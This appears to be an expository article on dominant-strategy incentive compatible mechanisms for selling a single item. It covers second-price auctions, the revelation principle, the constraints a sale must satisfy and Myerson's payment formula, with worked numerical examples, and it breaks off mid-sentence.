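# Dominant-strategy incentive compatible mechanisms for selling a single item: how the class is defined and characterised

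## Selling one item to bidders with private values

A mechanism for selling a single item is a set of rules for choosing a winner and charging payments. It is dominant-strategy incentive compatible if every bidder does best by truthfully reporting what the item is worth to them, whatever the other bidders report. The best-known example is the second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Many other mechanisms have this property, including a fixed take-it-or-leave-it price and certain lotteries. Economists and computer scientists study the class because sellers rarely know what buyers would pay, and these mechanisms elicit that information without requiring bidders to guess what their rivals will do.

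The setting has one seller, one indivisible item and n bidders, numbered 1 to n. Bidder i has a value for the item, written v_i, which is the most that bidder would pay for it. Only bidder i knows v_i. The symbol v_-i stands for the values of all the other bidders, and a profile is a list with one reported value for each bidder. Since the outcome may depend on chance, x_i denotes the probability that bidder i wins and p_i the payment that bidder i expects to make. Bidder i's gain is then

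v_i x_i − p_i.

A bidder who gets an item worth 10 for a price of 7 gains 3. A bidder who pays 4 for a half chance of the same item gains 10 × ½ − 4 = 1 on average. Losers may have to pay too, since a payment need not depend on winning.

This formula for the gain assumes that bidders are risk neutral, so a half chance of an item worth 10 counts for as much as 5 in cash. A cautious bidder might refuse to pay 4 for that half chance, and the formula would then misdescribe the choice. *Optimal Auction Design* (Myerson, 1981) explicitly assumes that both the seller and the bidders are risk neutral. The assumption matters little unless the seller uses lotteries. Without them, once the rivals' bids are fixed, a bidder compares winning at a definite price with getting nothing, and anyone who prefers more money to less makes the same comparison.

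The other assumption is that values are private in a fairly strong sense, meaning that bidders differ only in their tastes or their uses for the item. In Myerson's example of a painting, other bidders may not know how much a bidder enjoys looking at it, or may not know of evidence the bidder has about whether it is an old master or a copy. Learning a rival's value gives a bidder no reason to revise their own if they differ only in enjoyment, but if the rival may have evidence about the painting, a low value suggests that it could be a copy, and the bidder might lower their own value in response.

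### The second-price auction

Suppose three bidders value an item at 10, 7 and 3. Each submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. If all three bid their values, bidder 1 wins, pays 7 and gains 3, while the other two gain nothing. None of them can do better by changing only their own bid. Bidder 1 still pays 7 with any bid above 7, and gives up the gain of 3 with any bid below 7. Bidder 2 can win only by bidding more than 10, and would then pay 10 for an item they value at 7. Bidder 3 would also have to bid more than 10 to win, and would lose 7.

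Bidding truthfully is a best response to any rival bids, not only to the truthful ones considered so far. Let t be the highest bid among bidder i's rivals. If i bids above t, she wins, pays t and gains v_i − t. If she bids below t, she loses and gains zero.

Suppose first that v_i is greater than t, so winning is profitable. A bid of v_i wins at price t, and so does any other bid above t. If bidder i bids below t, they miss a profitable purchase.

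If v_i is less than t, winning would cost bidder i more than the item is worth to them. A bid of v_i loses, which is the best outcome for bidder i. Any other bid below t also loses, and a bid above t wins the item at a loss. If v_i equals t, winning and losing are both worth zero, so the bid does not matter. A bid equal to t leads to a draw between winning and losing, which cannot be better than the better of those two outcomes.

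The gains of a bidder whose value is 10 show the pattern:

| Highest rival bid | Gain from bidding 8 | Gain from bidding 10 | Gain from bidding 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 9 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | −2 |

A strategy is dominant if it does at least as well as every alternative, whatever the other players do. Bidding one's value is the only dominant strategy here. Any other bid does strictly worse than bidding one's value when the rival bid lies between the two, as the rows for 9 and 12 show.

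William Vickrey proposed this rule in 1961 in *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* and defended it with essentially the same argument. He added the condition, which still applies, that the bidders must not collude. If bidders 1 and 2 agreed that bidder 2 would bid nothing, the price would fall from 7 to 3. He also saw a practical benefit, since each bidder needs to work out only what the item is worth to them, "at a considerable saving in mental strain".

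In a first-price auction, the winner pays their own bid, so bidding one's value guarantees a gain of zero. Bidders therefore bid below their values, and the best bid depends on the others' bids. If the rivals bid 7 and 3, bidder 1 should bid slightly over 7, but if they bid 5 and 2, slightly over 5 is better. No bid is best in both situations, so no strategy is dominant.

Predicting bids in a first-price auction requires an assumption about what bidders believe about one another. Vickrey worked out the case in which every value is equally likely to lie anywhere between zero and a common maximum, and all bidders know this. With N bidders, each should bid (N − 1)/N of their value, provided the others do so too. Three bidders with values of 10, 7 and 3 would then bid about 6.67, 4.67 and 2, and the seller would collect 6.67, compared with 7 under the second-price rule. Over many draws of the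 values, the two rules yield the same average price in this case, so the seller loses no revenue on average by charging only the second-highest bid.

The recipe is not always reliable, though. *Mechanism Design and Approximation* (Hartline, 2016) reports a classroom experiment in which 21 students drew values between 0 and 4 and played two-bidder first-price auctions for real money. In theory they should have bid half their value, but they tended to bid more. Vickrey also found that when bidders' values come from different ranges, the item may go to someone who values it less than a rival does.

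Truthful bidding may not be dominant even when the winner's own bid does not affect the price, as Vickrey's discussion of a third-price auction shows. In this auction, the highest bidder pays the third-highest bid. If bidder 2 values the item at 7 and the others bid 10 and 3, an honest bid of 7 loses, but a bid of 11 wins at a price of 3, for a gain of 4. Overbidding is profitable because bidder 2 must beat 10 to win but then pays only 3. In the second-price auction, the price the winner pays equals the bid they have to beat.

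### Direct mechanisms and the revelation principle

In both sealed-bid auctions, each bidder submits a single number. Other ways of selling can involve shouting, waiting, several rounds of offers or entry fees, and can be arbitrarily complex. In a direct mechanism, each bidder only reports a value, privately, and a pair of rules (x, p) maps the profile of reports to an outcome. The rule x gives each bidder i a probability x_i of winning, and p gives bidder i's expected payment p_i.

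Ozdaglar (2005), in *Mechanism Design and the Revelation Principle*, writes the two sealed-bid auctions in this form. Ties aside, both set x_i to 1 for the highest report and to 0 for the rest. The winner's p_i is the highest rival report under the second-price rule and the winner's own report under the first-price rule. "Direct" means only that bidders report values. They may lie, and in a first-price auction they will. A direct mechanism is dominant-strategy incentive compatible (DSIC) when truthful reporting is a dominant strategy for every bidder at every value. This condition amounts to a list of inequalities, one for each lie a bidder could tell.

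By the revelation principle, considering only direct mechanisms does not rule out any outcomes that can be achieved in dominant strategies. For any selling procedure in which each bidder has a dominant strategy at each possible value, there is a DSIC direct mechanism that gives the same winning probabilities and the same payments at every list of values.

In an ascending auction, for example, a displayed price rises steadily from zero. Bidders may leave at any moment but may not return, and when only one remains, that bidder wins at the price where the last rival left. Staying until the price reaches one's value is a dominant strategy. While bidder i stays, the others see only that i is still there, so their plans fix the price t at which the last of them will leave. Bidder i can only choose whether to stay until t and win at that price. With values of 10, 7 and 3, bidder 3 leaves at 3, bidder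 2 leaves at 7, and bidder 1 wins at 7.

The seller could replace the live ascending auction with a machine. Each bidder types in a value, and the machine withdraws the bidder when the price reaches it. The bidder with the highest report wins and pays the second-highest report, so the machine is a second-price auction. Vickrey arrived at his rule in much the same way, by looking for a sealed-bid procedure that would match the ascending auction. If bidder 2 types 12 instead of the true value of 7, the machine keeps bidder 2 in too long and buys the item for 10, a loss of 3. Bidder 2 would lose the same amount by staying in the live auction until the price reached 12.

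Dasgupta, Hammond and Maskin (1979) prove the general statement in *The Implementation of Social Choice Rules*. Their short proof builds a direct mechanism from the original procedure. A strategy is a complete plan for playing the original procedure, and s_i(v_i) is bidder i's dominant strategy when their value is v_i. In the direct mechanism, the seller collects a report from each bidder, plays the dominant strategy for that reported value on the bidder's behalf, and carries out the outcome the original procedure prescribes for those strategies.

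Suppose bidder i has value v_i but reports some other number w, while the others report v_-i, truthfully or not. The lie changes only the strategy the seller plays for bidder i, from s_i(v_i) to s_i(w). Since s_i(v_i) is dominant for a bidder with value v_i, it does at least as well as s_i(w) against any rival strategies, including those the seller plays here, so the lie cannot raise v_i x_i − p_i. This holds for every bidder, value, lie and set of rival reports, so telling the truth is a dominant strategy. As Myerson puts it, a bidder who could gain by lying to the seller could already have gained in the original game by "lying to himself". When all bidders tell the truth, the seller plays the strategies they would have chosen, so the outcome is the same as in the original game.

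The revelation principle guarantees that truth is a best report, but not that it is the only one. The proof needs s_i(v_i) to do well only against strategies that rivals would use at some value, and the direct mechanism leaves out all others. If a lie did worse than the truth only against a strategy that is left out, it now does equally well. Dasgupta and colleagues give a two-person example (not an auction) in which this happens to both players at once, and if both tell the lie, they get an outcome on which they could jointly improve. The example depends on players who are indifferent between some outcomes, and Dasgupta and colleagues think it reasonable to expect such players to tell the truth.

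Jarman and Meisner (2017) point out in *Deterministic Mechanisms, the Revelation Principle, and Ex-Post Constraints* that a bidder with several dominant strategies may choose among them at random. The equivalent direct mechanism must then be random even if the original mechanism was not.

An ascending auction and its direct version can also differ in what the seller learns. Bidder 1 wins the ascending auction at 7 without disclosing the value of 10, but reports that value to the seller in the direct version. In *Stable Mechanisms*, Feng and Liu (2026) study sellers who use what they learn from one sale to redesign the next, a setting where the standard revelation principle is too weak because it preserves outcomes but not information. They think a direct mechanism is often better understood as a theoretical representation than as a procedure anyone would run. The representation is still sufficient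 for determining which outcomes a seller can bring about with dominant strategies.

### Where the ideas come from

*Vickrey Auctions in Practice* (Lucking-Reiley, 2000) traces second-price sales to nineteenth-century stamp collecting. The theory began later, with Vickrey's 1961 article, which modelled an auction as a game among bidders with private information. In *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (1973), the philosopher Allan Gibbard studied a much wider class of games, including voting, and proved that only trivial ones give every player a dominant strategy whatever their preferences. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), Gibbard's article also contains the first version of the revelation principle.

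Several economists then independently extended the principle from dominant strategies to games in which players act on beliefs about each other. Myerson did so in *Incentive Compatibility and the Bargaining Problem* (1977), which appeared in a journal in 1979. His 1981 article on optimal auctions applied the principle to a seller with a single object, and most later work on the subject uses that article's framework of winning probabilities and expected payments.

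Gibbard's theorem does not rule out the second-price auction, because it applies only to mechanisms that give participants a dominant strategy for every possible set of preferences, and bidders with private values have a narrower range of preferences. Each bidder i cares only about whether they get the item and what they pay, and a single number, v_i, determines how they trade one off against the other.

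## The three constraints: feasibility, truthfulness and participation

Myerson imposed three constraints that a pair of rules (x, p) must satisfy to describe a workable sale. The winning probabilities must sum to at most one, because there is only one object. No bidder may gain by lying, because the seller cannot prevent a profitable lie. No bidder may do better by staying away, because nobody has to take part. He stated the second and third constraints as averages over the values the other bidders might have. In DSIC and individually rational mechanisms, both hold at every profile of values.

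Feasibility concerns each profile v separately:

x_i(v) ≥ 0 for every bidder i, and x_1(v) + … + x_n(v) ≤ 1.

The sum can be less than 1 because the seller may keep the item. The seller can implement any such list of probabilities with one random draw. If x_1 is 0.5 and x_2 is 0.3, the seller picks a random number between 0 and 1, gives the item to bidder 1 if the number is below 0.5 and to bidder 2 if it is between 0.5 and 0.8, and otherwise keeps it.

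Truthfulness (DSIC) compares an honest report with a lie:

v_i x_i(v_i, v_-i) − p_i(v_i, v_-i) ≥ v_i x_i(w, v_-i) − p_i(w, v_-i)

for every bidder i, every true value v_i, every false report w, and every list v_-i of reports by the others. The notation (w, v_-i) stands for the profile in which bidder i reports w and the others report v_-i. The true value v_i multiplies the winning probability on both sides, because a lie changes the bidder's chances and payment but not what the item is worth to them. The rivals' reports are also the same on both sides. A lie must therefore fail to pay against each list of rival reports taken by itself, and a loss against one list cannot make up for a gain against another.

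When the mechanism uses a lottery, the inequality compares a bidder's expected gains before the draw. Computer scientists call a mechanism that satisfies this inequality truthful in expectation. A bidder who could see the draw in advance might still want to lie.

The inequality does not depend on how likely the various values are. *Foundations of Dominant Strategy Mechanisms* (Chung and Ely, 2004) points out that a mechanism that is DSIC under one probability distribution of values is DSIC under every other distribution over the same possible values. A seller can therefore be wrong about these probabilities without giving any buyer a reason to lie.

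The third constraint, individual rationality, is

v_i x_i(v) − p_i(v) ≥ 0 for every bidder i and every profile v,

where v_i is both the true value and the report. Zero is the gain from staying away, since an absent bidder neither wins nor pays. Giannakopoulos and Hahn (2024), in *Discrete Single-Parameter Optimal Auction Design*, fold this constraint into truthfulness by adding "abstain" to the reports a bidder can make, with a winning probability and payment of zero. Individual rationality then rules out one more profitable lie.

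### Why ex post and dominant-strategy truthfulness coincide

A mechanism is ex post incentive compatible if no bidder, even knowing everyone's true values, could gain by lying while the others tell the truth. For direct mechanisms with private values, this condition is the same list of inequalities as DSIC, even though DSIC also covers rivals who lie.

Suppose bidder 2's value is 3 but they report 7. Bidder 1's winning probability and payment depend on the reported 7, and bidder 1's own value does not depend on anything bidder 2 knows. Bidder 1 therefore faces the same choice as if bidder 2 had truthfully reported 7, which ex post incentive compatibility already covers. Any list of rival reports would be truthful for some set of rivals, so a mechanism that is incentive compatible against all truthful reports is incentive compatible against all reports. *Robust mechanism design* (Bergemann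 and Morris, 2005) states the general equivalence of ex post and dominant-strategy incentive compatibility under private values.

The argument breaks down for Myerson's painting, where one bidder may have evidence that it is a copy. If bidder 2 has such evidence but reports as if the painting were an old master, bidder 1 may pay an old master's price for a painting worth much less to them. Reporting truthfully can then be a bidder's best choice only if the other bidders also report truthfully.

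The two conditions can also differ under private values if the mechanism is not direct. Consider an open auction in which bidders call out rising bids. If we ignore the size of the increments, raising the bid in small steps up to one's value is a best response to rivals who do the same, whatever their values. But it is not a best response to every strategy a rival could adopt. Suppose a rival plans to drop out if bidder 1 opens with a bid of 6, and otherwise to bid up to 12. Bidder 1, whose value is 10, gains 4 by opening at 6 and nothing by bidding in small steps.

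Nisan (2007) proves in *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)* that the gap disappears once the seller removes every action that no bidder would take at any value. A direct mechanism does this by accepting only values as reports. For this reason, *Truthful, Credible, and Optimal Auctions for Matroids via Blockchains and Commitments* (2025) uses the term "DSIC" for direct mechanisms and "ex post" for indirect ones, and notes that the direct version of an ex post truthful mechanism is DSIC.

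Bayesian incentive compatibility (BIC) requires only that truthful reporting maximise a bidder's expected utility, given the bidder's beliefs about the others' values and assuming the others report truthfully. Every DSIC mechanism is also BIC, because inequalities that hold at every profile still hold after averaging, but a BIC mechanism need not be DSIC.

### Participation and the level of payments

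Individual rationality as stated above averages over the mechanism's own draw. It allows a bidder to pay 4 for a half chance of an item worth 10, which leaves the bidder 4 worse off after losing the draw. A stricter version requires that no bidder end up worse off under any outcome of the draw. With a single item, this stricter version does not reduce the seller's revenue. *Optimal Auctions with Correlated Bidders are Easy* (Dobzinski, Fu and Kleinberg, 2011) shows this by charging only the winner, at a price of p_i/x_i. In the example, the winner pays 4 ÷ ½ = 8 and the loser pays nothing. The expected payment is still 4, so the truthfulness inequalities do not change, and individual rationality ensures that p_i/x_i ≤ v_i.

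A weaker version, interim individual rationality, averages over the other bidders' values as well. For example, a seller could run a second-price auction with two bidders, each equally likely to have a value of 1, 2 or 3, and add a side bet in which bidder 1 pays 5 if bidder 2 reports 3 and receives 5 if bidder 2 reports 1. The bet is worth zero on average, so bidder 1 still does not lose on average by taking part. Truthful bidding remains a dominant strategy because bidder 1's report has no effect on the bet. But bidder 1 loses 5 whenever bidder 2 reports 3, and may well refuse to take part.

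Dobzinski and colleagues raise this objection to a well-known mechanism by Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean, which uses correlation between the bidders' values to give the seller the whole gain from trade on average. Bidders break even in expectation, but the mechanism often charges them far more than the item is worth to them.

The side bet also shows that truthfulness does not determine how much a bidder pays. The seller can add to p_i any amount that depends only on v_-i, because it appears on both sides of the DSIC inequality and cancels. Many authors therefore add a condition that limits payments.

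One such condition is that the seller never pays a bidder, so p_i(v) ≥ 0 at every profile. This excludes some reasonable mechanisms. Conitzer's dissertation chapter *Mechanism Design* describes a second-price auction with rebates, due to Ruggiero Cavallo, in which each of the n bidders receives 1/n of the second-highest bid among the others. Suppose three bidders report 10, 7 and 3. Bidder 1 wins and pays 7. The second-highest rival report is 3 for bidders 1 and 2, who each receive 1, and 7 for bidder 3, who receives 2.33. The seller keeps 2.67 of the 7. Truthful bidding is still a dominant strategy because no bidder's report affects their own rebate. The rule suits a group that wants to give the item to whoever values it most and keep as much of the money as possible among its members.

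Another common condition is that a bidder who reports zero pays nothing, so p_i(0, v_-i) = 0 for every list of rival reports. If zero is a possible value, a DSIC mechanism satisfies this condition exactly when it satisfies both individual rationality and the ban on payments to bidders. Suppose first that the condition holds. A bidder with value v_i could report 0, pay nothing and gain v_i x_i(0, v_-i), which is at least zero. Truthful reporting does at least as well, so individual rationality holds. A bidder with value zero cares only about the payment and would lie if some report led to a payment below zero, so no report does. Conversely, individual rationality at value zero implies that p_i(0, v_-i) is at most zero, and the ban on payments to bidders implies that it is at least zero.

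Dobzinski and colleagues add zero to each bidder's list of possible values, even if that value never occurs, so they need no separate participation inequality. Nisan normalises random mechanisms slightly differently, by having a bidder with the lowest possible value always lose and pay nothing.

A seller may also be required to sell, in which case the winning probabilities must sum to exactly 1 at every profile. The second-price auction meets this condition, but a fixed price above the lowest possible value does not, since every bidder may decline it. The condition is very costly to a seller with a single bidder. That bidder wins whatever they report and would choose the report with the lowest payment, so the price must be the same for every value. Individual rationality then limits the price to the lowest possible value, and if that value is zero, the seller has to give the item away.

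### Two bidders with three possible values

If each bidder has finitely many possible values, the constraints form a finite system. For example, if two bidders each have a value of 1, 2 or 3, there are nine profiles. A mechanism specifies a winning probability and a payment for each bidder at each profile, which makes 36 unknowns. Truthfulness requires 2 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 36 inequalities, one for each combination of bidder, true value, lie and rival report. Individual rationality adds 18, one for each bidder at each profile. Feasibility adds 9, one for each profile, and also requires the 18 winning probabilities to be non-negative.

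The table shows how three selling rules fare. In the first two, the highest report wins and a fair coin breaks ties. The third rule sells at a price of 2 to every bidder who reports 2 or more.

| Rule | Truthfulness (36) | Participation (18) | Feasibility (9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price auction | all hold | all hold | all hold |
| Pay your bid | 8 fail | all hold | all hold |
| Price of 2 for everyone | all hold | all hold | 4 fail |

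Under the second-price rule, bidder 1 has the following winning probabilities and expected payments:

| Bidder 1 reports | Bidder 2 reports 1 | Bidder 2 reports 2 | Bidder 2 reports 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wins ½, pays ½ | wins 0, pays 0 | wins 0, pays 0 |
| 2 | wins 1, pays 1 | wins ½, pays 1 | wins 0, pays 0 |
| 3 | wins 1, pays 1 | wins 1, pays 2 | wins ½, pays 1½ |

Each truthfulness inequality for bidder 1 compares two cells in the same column. In the middle column, bidder 2 reports 2. If bidder 1's value is 3, reporting 3 yields a gain of 3 − 2 = 1, reporting 2 yields 1½ − 1 = ½, and reporting 1 yields zero. If the value is 2, every report yields zero. If the value is 1, reporting 1 yields zero, reporting 2 yields −½, and reporting 3 yields −1. All six inequalities in this column hold. The same calculation shows that they hold in the other two columns and in the table for bidder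 2. No truthful bidder loses money, and the two winning probabilities sum to 1 at each profile.

Under pay-your-bid, truthful bidders always gain zero, so individual rationality holds. But truthfulness fails. If bidder 1 has a value of 3 and bidder 2 reports 1, bidder 1 can report 2, still win, and gain 1, which violates the required inequality 3 − 3 ≥ 3 − 2. Each bidder has four such profitable lies, counting each combination of true value, false report and rival report separately.

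The third rule gives nobody a reason to lie. A bidder with value 3 gains 1 by accepting the price of 2, a bidder with value 2 is indifferent, and a bidder with value 1 would lose by accepting. The rule violates only feasibility, because both bidders win when each reports 2 or 3, which happens at four of the nine profiles. It would work for selling copies of a computer program, where both bidders can win. To sell a single item, the seller can toss a coin whenever both bidders accept and charge 2 to the winner alone, and all the inequalities then hold. Feasibility is the only constraint that links the two bidders, since the truthfulness and participation inequalities for bidder 1 contain none of bidder 2's probabilities or payments.

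Some of the inequalities are redundant. Giannakopoulos and Hahn, adapting a result of Alexey Malakhov and Rakesh Vohra, prove that it is enough to rule out lies to neighbouring values, which here reduces the 36 truthfulness inequalities to 24. Suppose bidder 1 has a value of 3 and considers reporting 1. Reporting 2 is no better than telling the truth. Reporting 1 is no better than reporting 2 for a bidder whose value is 2, and the same is true for a bidder whose value is 3, since winning is worth more to them and a report of 2 wins at least as often as a report of 1. Of the 18 participation inequalities, only the 6 for bidders with value 1 are needed, because a bidder with a higher value could report 1 and gain at least as much as a bidder whose value is 1.

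The inequalities also leave some freedom in the payments. In the second-price table, bidder 1 pays 2 when the reports are 3 and 2. The seller could raise this payment to 2½ and change nothing else. Bidder 1's gain from reporting truthfully would fall from 1 to ½, the same as the gain from reporting 2, so bidder 1 would still have no reason to lie. Liu, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic implementation in single-item auctions*, likewise observe that under BIC the same choice of winners can go with several payment rules when values are discrete. Nisan notes that this freedom depends on gaps between the possible values.

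### Mixing two mechanisms

The unknowns in all of these inequalities are the probabilities and the payments. They are only added together or multiplied by known numbers such as v_i, so the constraints are linear. Any mixture of two mechanisms in the class is therefore also in the class.

If two mechanisms (x, p) and (x′, p′) satisfy the constraints, so does any random mixture of them. Suppose the seller uses the first with probability λ and the second with probability 1 − λ. Bidder i then wins with probability λx_i + (1 − λ)x′_i and expects to pay λp_i + (1 − λ)p′_i. For any given lie, let g be the bidder's gain from telling the truth minus the gain from the lie under the first mechanism, and g′ the same difference under the second. Under the mixture the difference is λg + (1 − λ)g′, which cannot be negative because neither g nor g′ is. The same argument works for individual rationality,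 feasibility and each of the optional conditions. It also holds when values can be any number in a range, because it does not depend on the number of possible values.

Suppose the seller tosses a fair coin to choose between the second-price auction and the repaired fixed price of 2. If the bidders report 3 and 1, bidder 1 wins under both rules and pays 1 in the auction or 2 at the fixed price, so the expected payment is 1½. If both report 1, bidder 1 wins the auction with probability ½ and expects to pay ½, but gets and pays nothing under the fixed price. Under the mixture, bidder 1 therefore wins with probability ¼ and expects to pay ¼.

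A set is convex if it contains every mixture of its members. Like a polygon, it may have corner points, which are members that are not mixtures of two others. The deterministic mechanisms do not form a convex set. Offering the item only to bidder 1 at a price of 2 is a deterministic mechanism, and so is making the same offer only to bidder 2. If the seller tosses a coin to choose between them, then at reports of 3 and 3 each bidder wins with probability ½, so the mixture is not deterministic. The requirement that each x_i be 0 or 1 is not a linear inequality, since it allows 0 and 1 but nothing in between.

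With two bidders and three possible values each, there are nine value profiles. At each profile, a deterministic rule gives the item to bidder 1, to bidder 2 or to nobody, so there are 3⁹ = 19,683 possible allocation rules. Liu and colleagues use a computer to check every rule in an example of this size. The number of rules triples with each additional profile, so exhaustive search soon becomes impractical.

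Conitzer and Sandholm (2002), in *Complexity of Mechanism Design*, studied a related problem in which a group chooses among outcomes without using payments and each member has finitely many possible preferences. They showed that finding a deterministic truthful mechanism that reaches a given goal is NP-complete even for two people, so no fast general method is known. If the mechanism may use lotteries, the problem becomes a linear programme (maximising a linear quantity subject to linear inequalities), which computers can solve efficiently.

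## Monotone allocation and the payment formula

Each truthfulness inequality concerns one bidder facing one list of rival reports, so it is enough to hold v_-i fixed and study a single bidder. That bidder's winning probability x(v) and expected payment p(v) then depend only on their own report v. Let u(v) = v x(v) − p(v) be the expected gain of a bidder who has value v and reports it truthfully. Possible values form an interval from 0 to some maximum.

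A mechanism is DSIC exactly when two conditions hold for every bidder and every v_-i:

- x(v) never falls as v rises (the allocation rule is monotone);
- p(v) = p(0) + v x(v) − ∫_0^v x(z) dz for every v.

The integral is the area under the graph of x between 0 and v. Economists call this result Myerson's lemma. Myerson proved it in 1981 for probabilities and payments averaged over the rivals' values, and the same steps work with v_-i fixed. *Lower Bounds for Prior Independent Algorithms* (2021) states it in this second form. The lemma doesn't depend on feasibility, so it also covers sales with many winners. For example, *Beyond Incentive Compatibility* (2026) uses it to study transaction fees, where x is the chance that a user's transaction gets confirmed.

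Cai (2014), *Myerson's Lemma (cont'd) and Revenue Optimization*, states the lemma in terms of implementable allocation rules, which are those that some payment rule makes DSIC. An allocation rule is implementable if and only if it is monotone, and for each monotone rule exactly one payment rule with p(0) = 0 makes it DSIC. A designer can therefore choose any monotone rule and calculate the payments from the formula.

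### From truthfulness to the formula

Suppose a bidder with value v′ reports v. They win with probability x(v) and pay p(v), just like a truthful bidder with value v, but the item is worth v′ − v more to them. Their gain is u(v) + (v′ − v) x(v), and truthfulness requires that honesty do at least as well:

u(v′) ≥ u(v) + (v′ − v) x(v).

Swapping the two values gives the inequality for a bidder with value v who reports v′. Put together, the two inequalities are

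(v′ − v) x(v) ≤ u(v′) − u(v) ≤ (v′ − v) x(v′).

If v′ is greater than v, dividing by v′ − v leaves x(v) ≤ x(v′), so the allocation rule must be monotone.

No payments can make a non-monotone allocation rule incentive compatible. Suppose the seller gives the item to the bidder with the second-highest report, and a bidder's rivals report 7 and 3. The bidder wins by reporting 5 and loses by reporting 10. Let d be the extra amount the bidder pays for reporting 5 instead of 10. For truthful reporting to be optimal, a bidder with value 5 must be willing to pay d for the item, so d is at most 5. A bidder with value 10 must be willing to lose rather than pay d for the item, so d is at least 10, which contradicts the first bound.

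To get the payment formula, cut the range from 0 to v into m equal steps and write down the double inequality for each step. When the steps are added up, the middle terms cancel except for u(v) − u(0). The left-hand terms add up to the area of m rectangles that fit under the graph of x, and the right-hand terms to the area of m rectangles that cover it. Because x never falls, the two totals differ by (v/m)(x(v) − x(0)), which shrinks to zero as m grows. Both totals close in on the area under the graph, so

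u(v) = u(0) + ∫_0^v x(z) dz.

A bidder who wins half the time gains 50 cents from each extra dollar of value. Since p(v) = v x(v) − u(v) and u(0) = −p(0), the payment formula follows.

Some textbook proofs work with the payment instead of the gain. *Myerson's Payment Characterization* (2025), a set of Brown University lecture notes, shows that wherever x has a slope, the slope of p at z is z times the slope of x, and then integrates to find p. This works for smooth rules but fails where x jumps, as it does in the second-price auction. There x is flat on both sides of the highest rival bid, so integrating would give a price of zero. The gain u never jumps, because the double inequality limits its change to at most v′ − v, so Myerson's proof, which uses u, is safer.

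The same notes illustrate the formula using the graph of x, with reports on the horizontal axis. A rectangle with width v and height x(v) has area v x(v). If p(0) = 0, the bidder's utility is the area of the part under the graph, and the payment is the area of the part above it. Under the first-price rule, a truthful bidder would pay the area of the whole rectangle.

*Preliminary notes on auction design* (kcb, 2008) also explains monotonicity geometrically. Each possible report w gives the bidder a fixed winning probability x(w) and a fixed payment p(w), so the gain from it, v x(w) − p(w), is a straight line in the true value v with slope x(w). Truthful reporting gives the bidder the largest of these gains, so u(v) is the height of the highest line at v. This makes u convex, meaning that its slope never falls. Since the slope of u is the winning probability, monotonicity is the same condition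 as the convexity of u.

### From the formula back to truthfulness

For the converse, suppose that x is monotone and that p follows the formula. A bidder with value v who reports w gains u(w) + (v − w) x(w), by the same reasoning as before. Subtracting this from u(v) gives the cost of the lie:

u(v) − u(w) − (v − w) x(w) = ∫_w^v [x(z) − x(w)] dz.

If w is below v, then x(z) is at least x(w) for every z between them, so the integral is nonnegative. If w is above v, the loss from misreporting is the area between the graph of x and the height x(w) from v to w, which is also nonnegative because x(z) is at most x(w) there. For any v and w, the bidder never gains by reporting w instead of v, so the mechanism is DSIC.

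### A rule with a half chance

Suppose that, against some fixed list of rival reports, a bidder never wins with a report below 4, wins with probability ½ with a report from 4 up to 10, and always wins with a report of 10 or more. The rule is monotone. With p(0) = 0, the formula gives three payments:

- Below 4, the bidder pays 0.
- From 4 up to 10, the payment is v/2 − (v − 4)/2 = 2.
- From 10 on, the payment is v − [6 × ½ + (v − 10)] = 7.

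The payment changes only where the winning probability does. Lecture notes from the University of Bonn prove this for every rule that rises in steps. Under such a rule, each jump up to the bidder's report adds to the payment the report at which the jump occurs times the size of the jump. Here the jump at 4 adds 4 × ½ = 2, and the jump at 10 adds 10 × ½ = 5. A coin toss between a price of 4 and a price of 10 would produce the same probabilities and expected payments.

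The table shows what bidders with values 8 and 12 gain from each kind of report.

| True value | Report below 4 | Report from 4 up to 10 | Report of 10 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 4 − 2 = **2** | 8 − 7 = 1 |
| 12 | 0 | 6 − 2 = 4 | 12 − 7 = **5** |

Both bidders do best by reporting their true values. The cost formula gives the same losses from misreporting without using the payments. If the bidder with value 8 reports 12, the graph lies ½ below x(12) = 1 between 8 and 10, so the loss is the area ½ × 2 = 1. If the bidder with value 12 reports 8, the graph lies ½ above x(8) = ½ between 10 and 12, so the loss is again 1.

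No other payment for a sure win would make truthful reporting optimal for every bidder. If the seller charged 8, a bidder with value 11 would gain 3 by reporting truthfully and 3.5 by reporting 8. If the seller charged 6, a bidder with value 9 would gain 2.5 by reporting truthfully and 3 by reporting 10. The extra half chance of winning must be worth buying for bidders with values just above 10 but not for those just below, so its price must equal its worth to a bidder with value 10, which is 5.

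### What participation does to p(0)

The formula does not determine the payment p(0) for each bidder and each list of rival reports. Two DSIC mechanisms with the same allocation rule can differ only in their values of p(0). In the second-price auction with rebates, if bidder 1 faces rival reports of 7 and 3 and receives a rebate of 1, then p(0) is −1, and bidder 1 pays −1 + 7 = 6 when bidding 10.

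As the previous section showed, individual rationality requires p(0) ≤ 0 and the ban on payments to bidders requires p(0) ≥ 0. Together they give p(0) = 0, so the allocation rule alone determines every payment.

This changes when the lowest possible value is a > 0. The integral then starts at a, and the formula leaves p(a) undetermined. Individual rationality requires p(a) ≤ a x(a), and the ban on payments to bidders requires p(a) ≥ 0, so p(a) can be anything from 0 to a x(a). If values run from 5 to 20 and the bidder always wins against the given rival reports, any price from 0 to 5 satisfies every constraint. A seller who wants to maximise revenue chooses the top of the range, where a bidder with the lowest value gains nothing.

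*Strictly strategy-proof auctions* (Escudé and Sinander, 2018) also allows for bidders who have a worthwhile alternative to taking part. If turning down the mechanism is worth w to a bidder, whatever their value for the item, the truthful gain u must be at least w at value zero. It is then at least w at all higher values too, because u never falls as the value rises. If w is 1, p(0) can be at most −1, so the seller has to pay a bidder with value zero at least 1 to take part.

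### Payments when values have gaps

The proof of the formula divides the range of values into ever smaller steps, which is impossible with finitely many possible values, so the allocation rule may not determine a unique price. Suppose a bidder's value is 1, 10 or 100, and the bidder wins with a report of 10 or 100. Both winning reports must have the same price q, since otherwise a bidder with one of these values would report the other. Let a report of 1 cost nothing. A bidder with value 10 buys if q is at most 10, and a bidder with value 1 declines if q is at least 1, so any price from 1 to 10 makes the rule truthful.

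Chung, Wu and Shi (2025), in *Foundations of Platform-Assisted Auctions*, make the general point. Rearranged in terms of payments, the double inequality is, for v′ above v,

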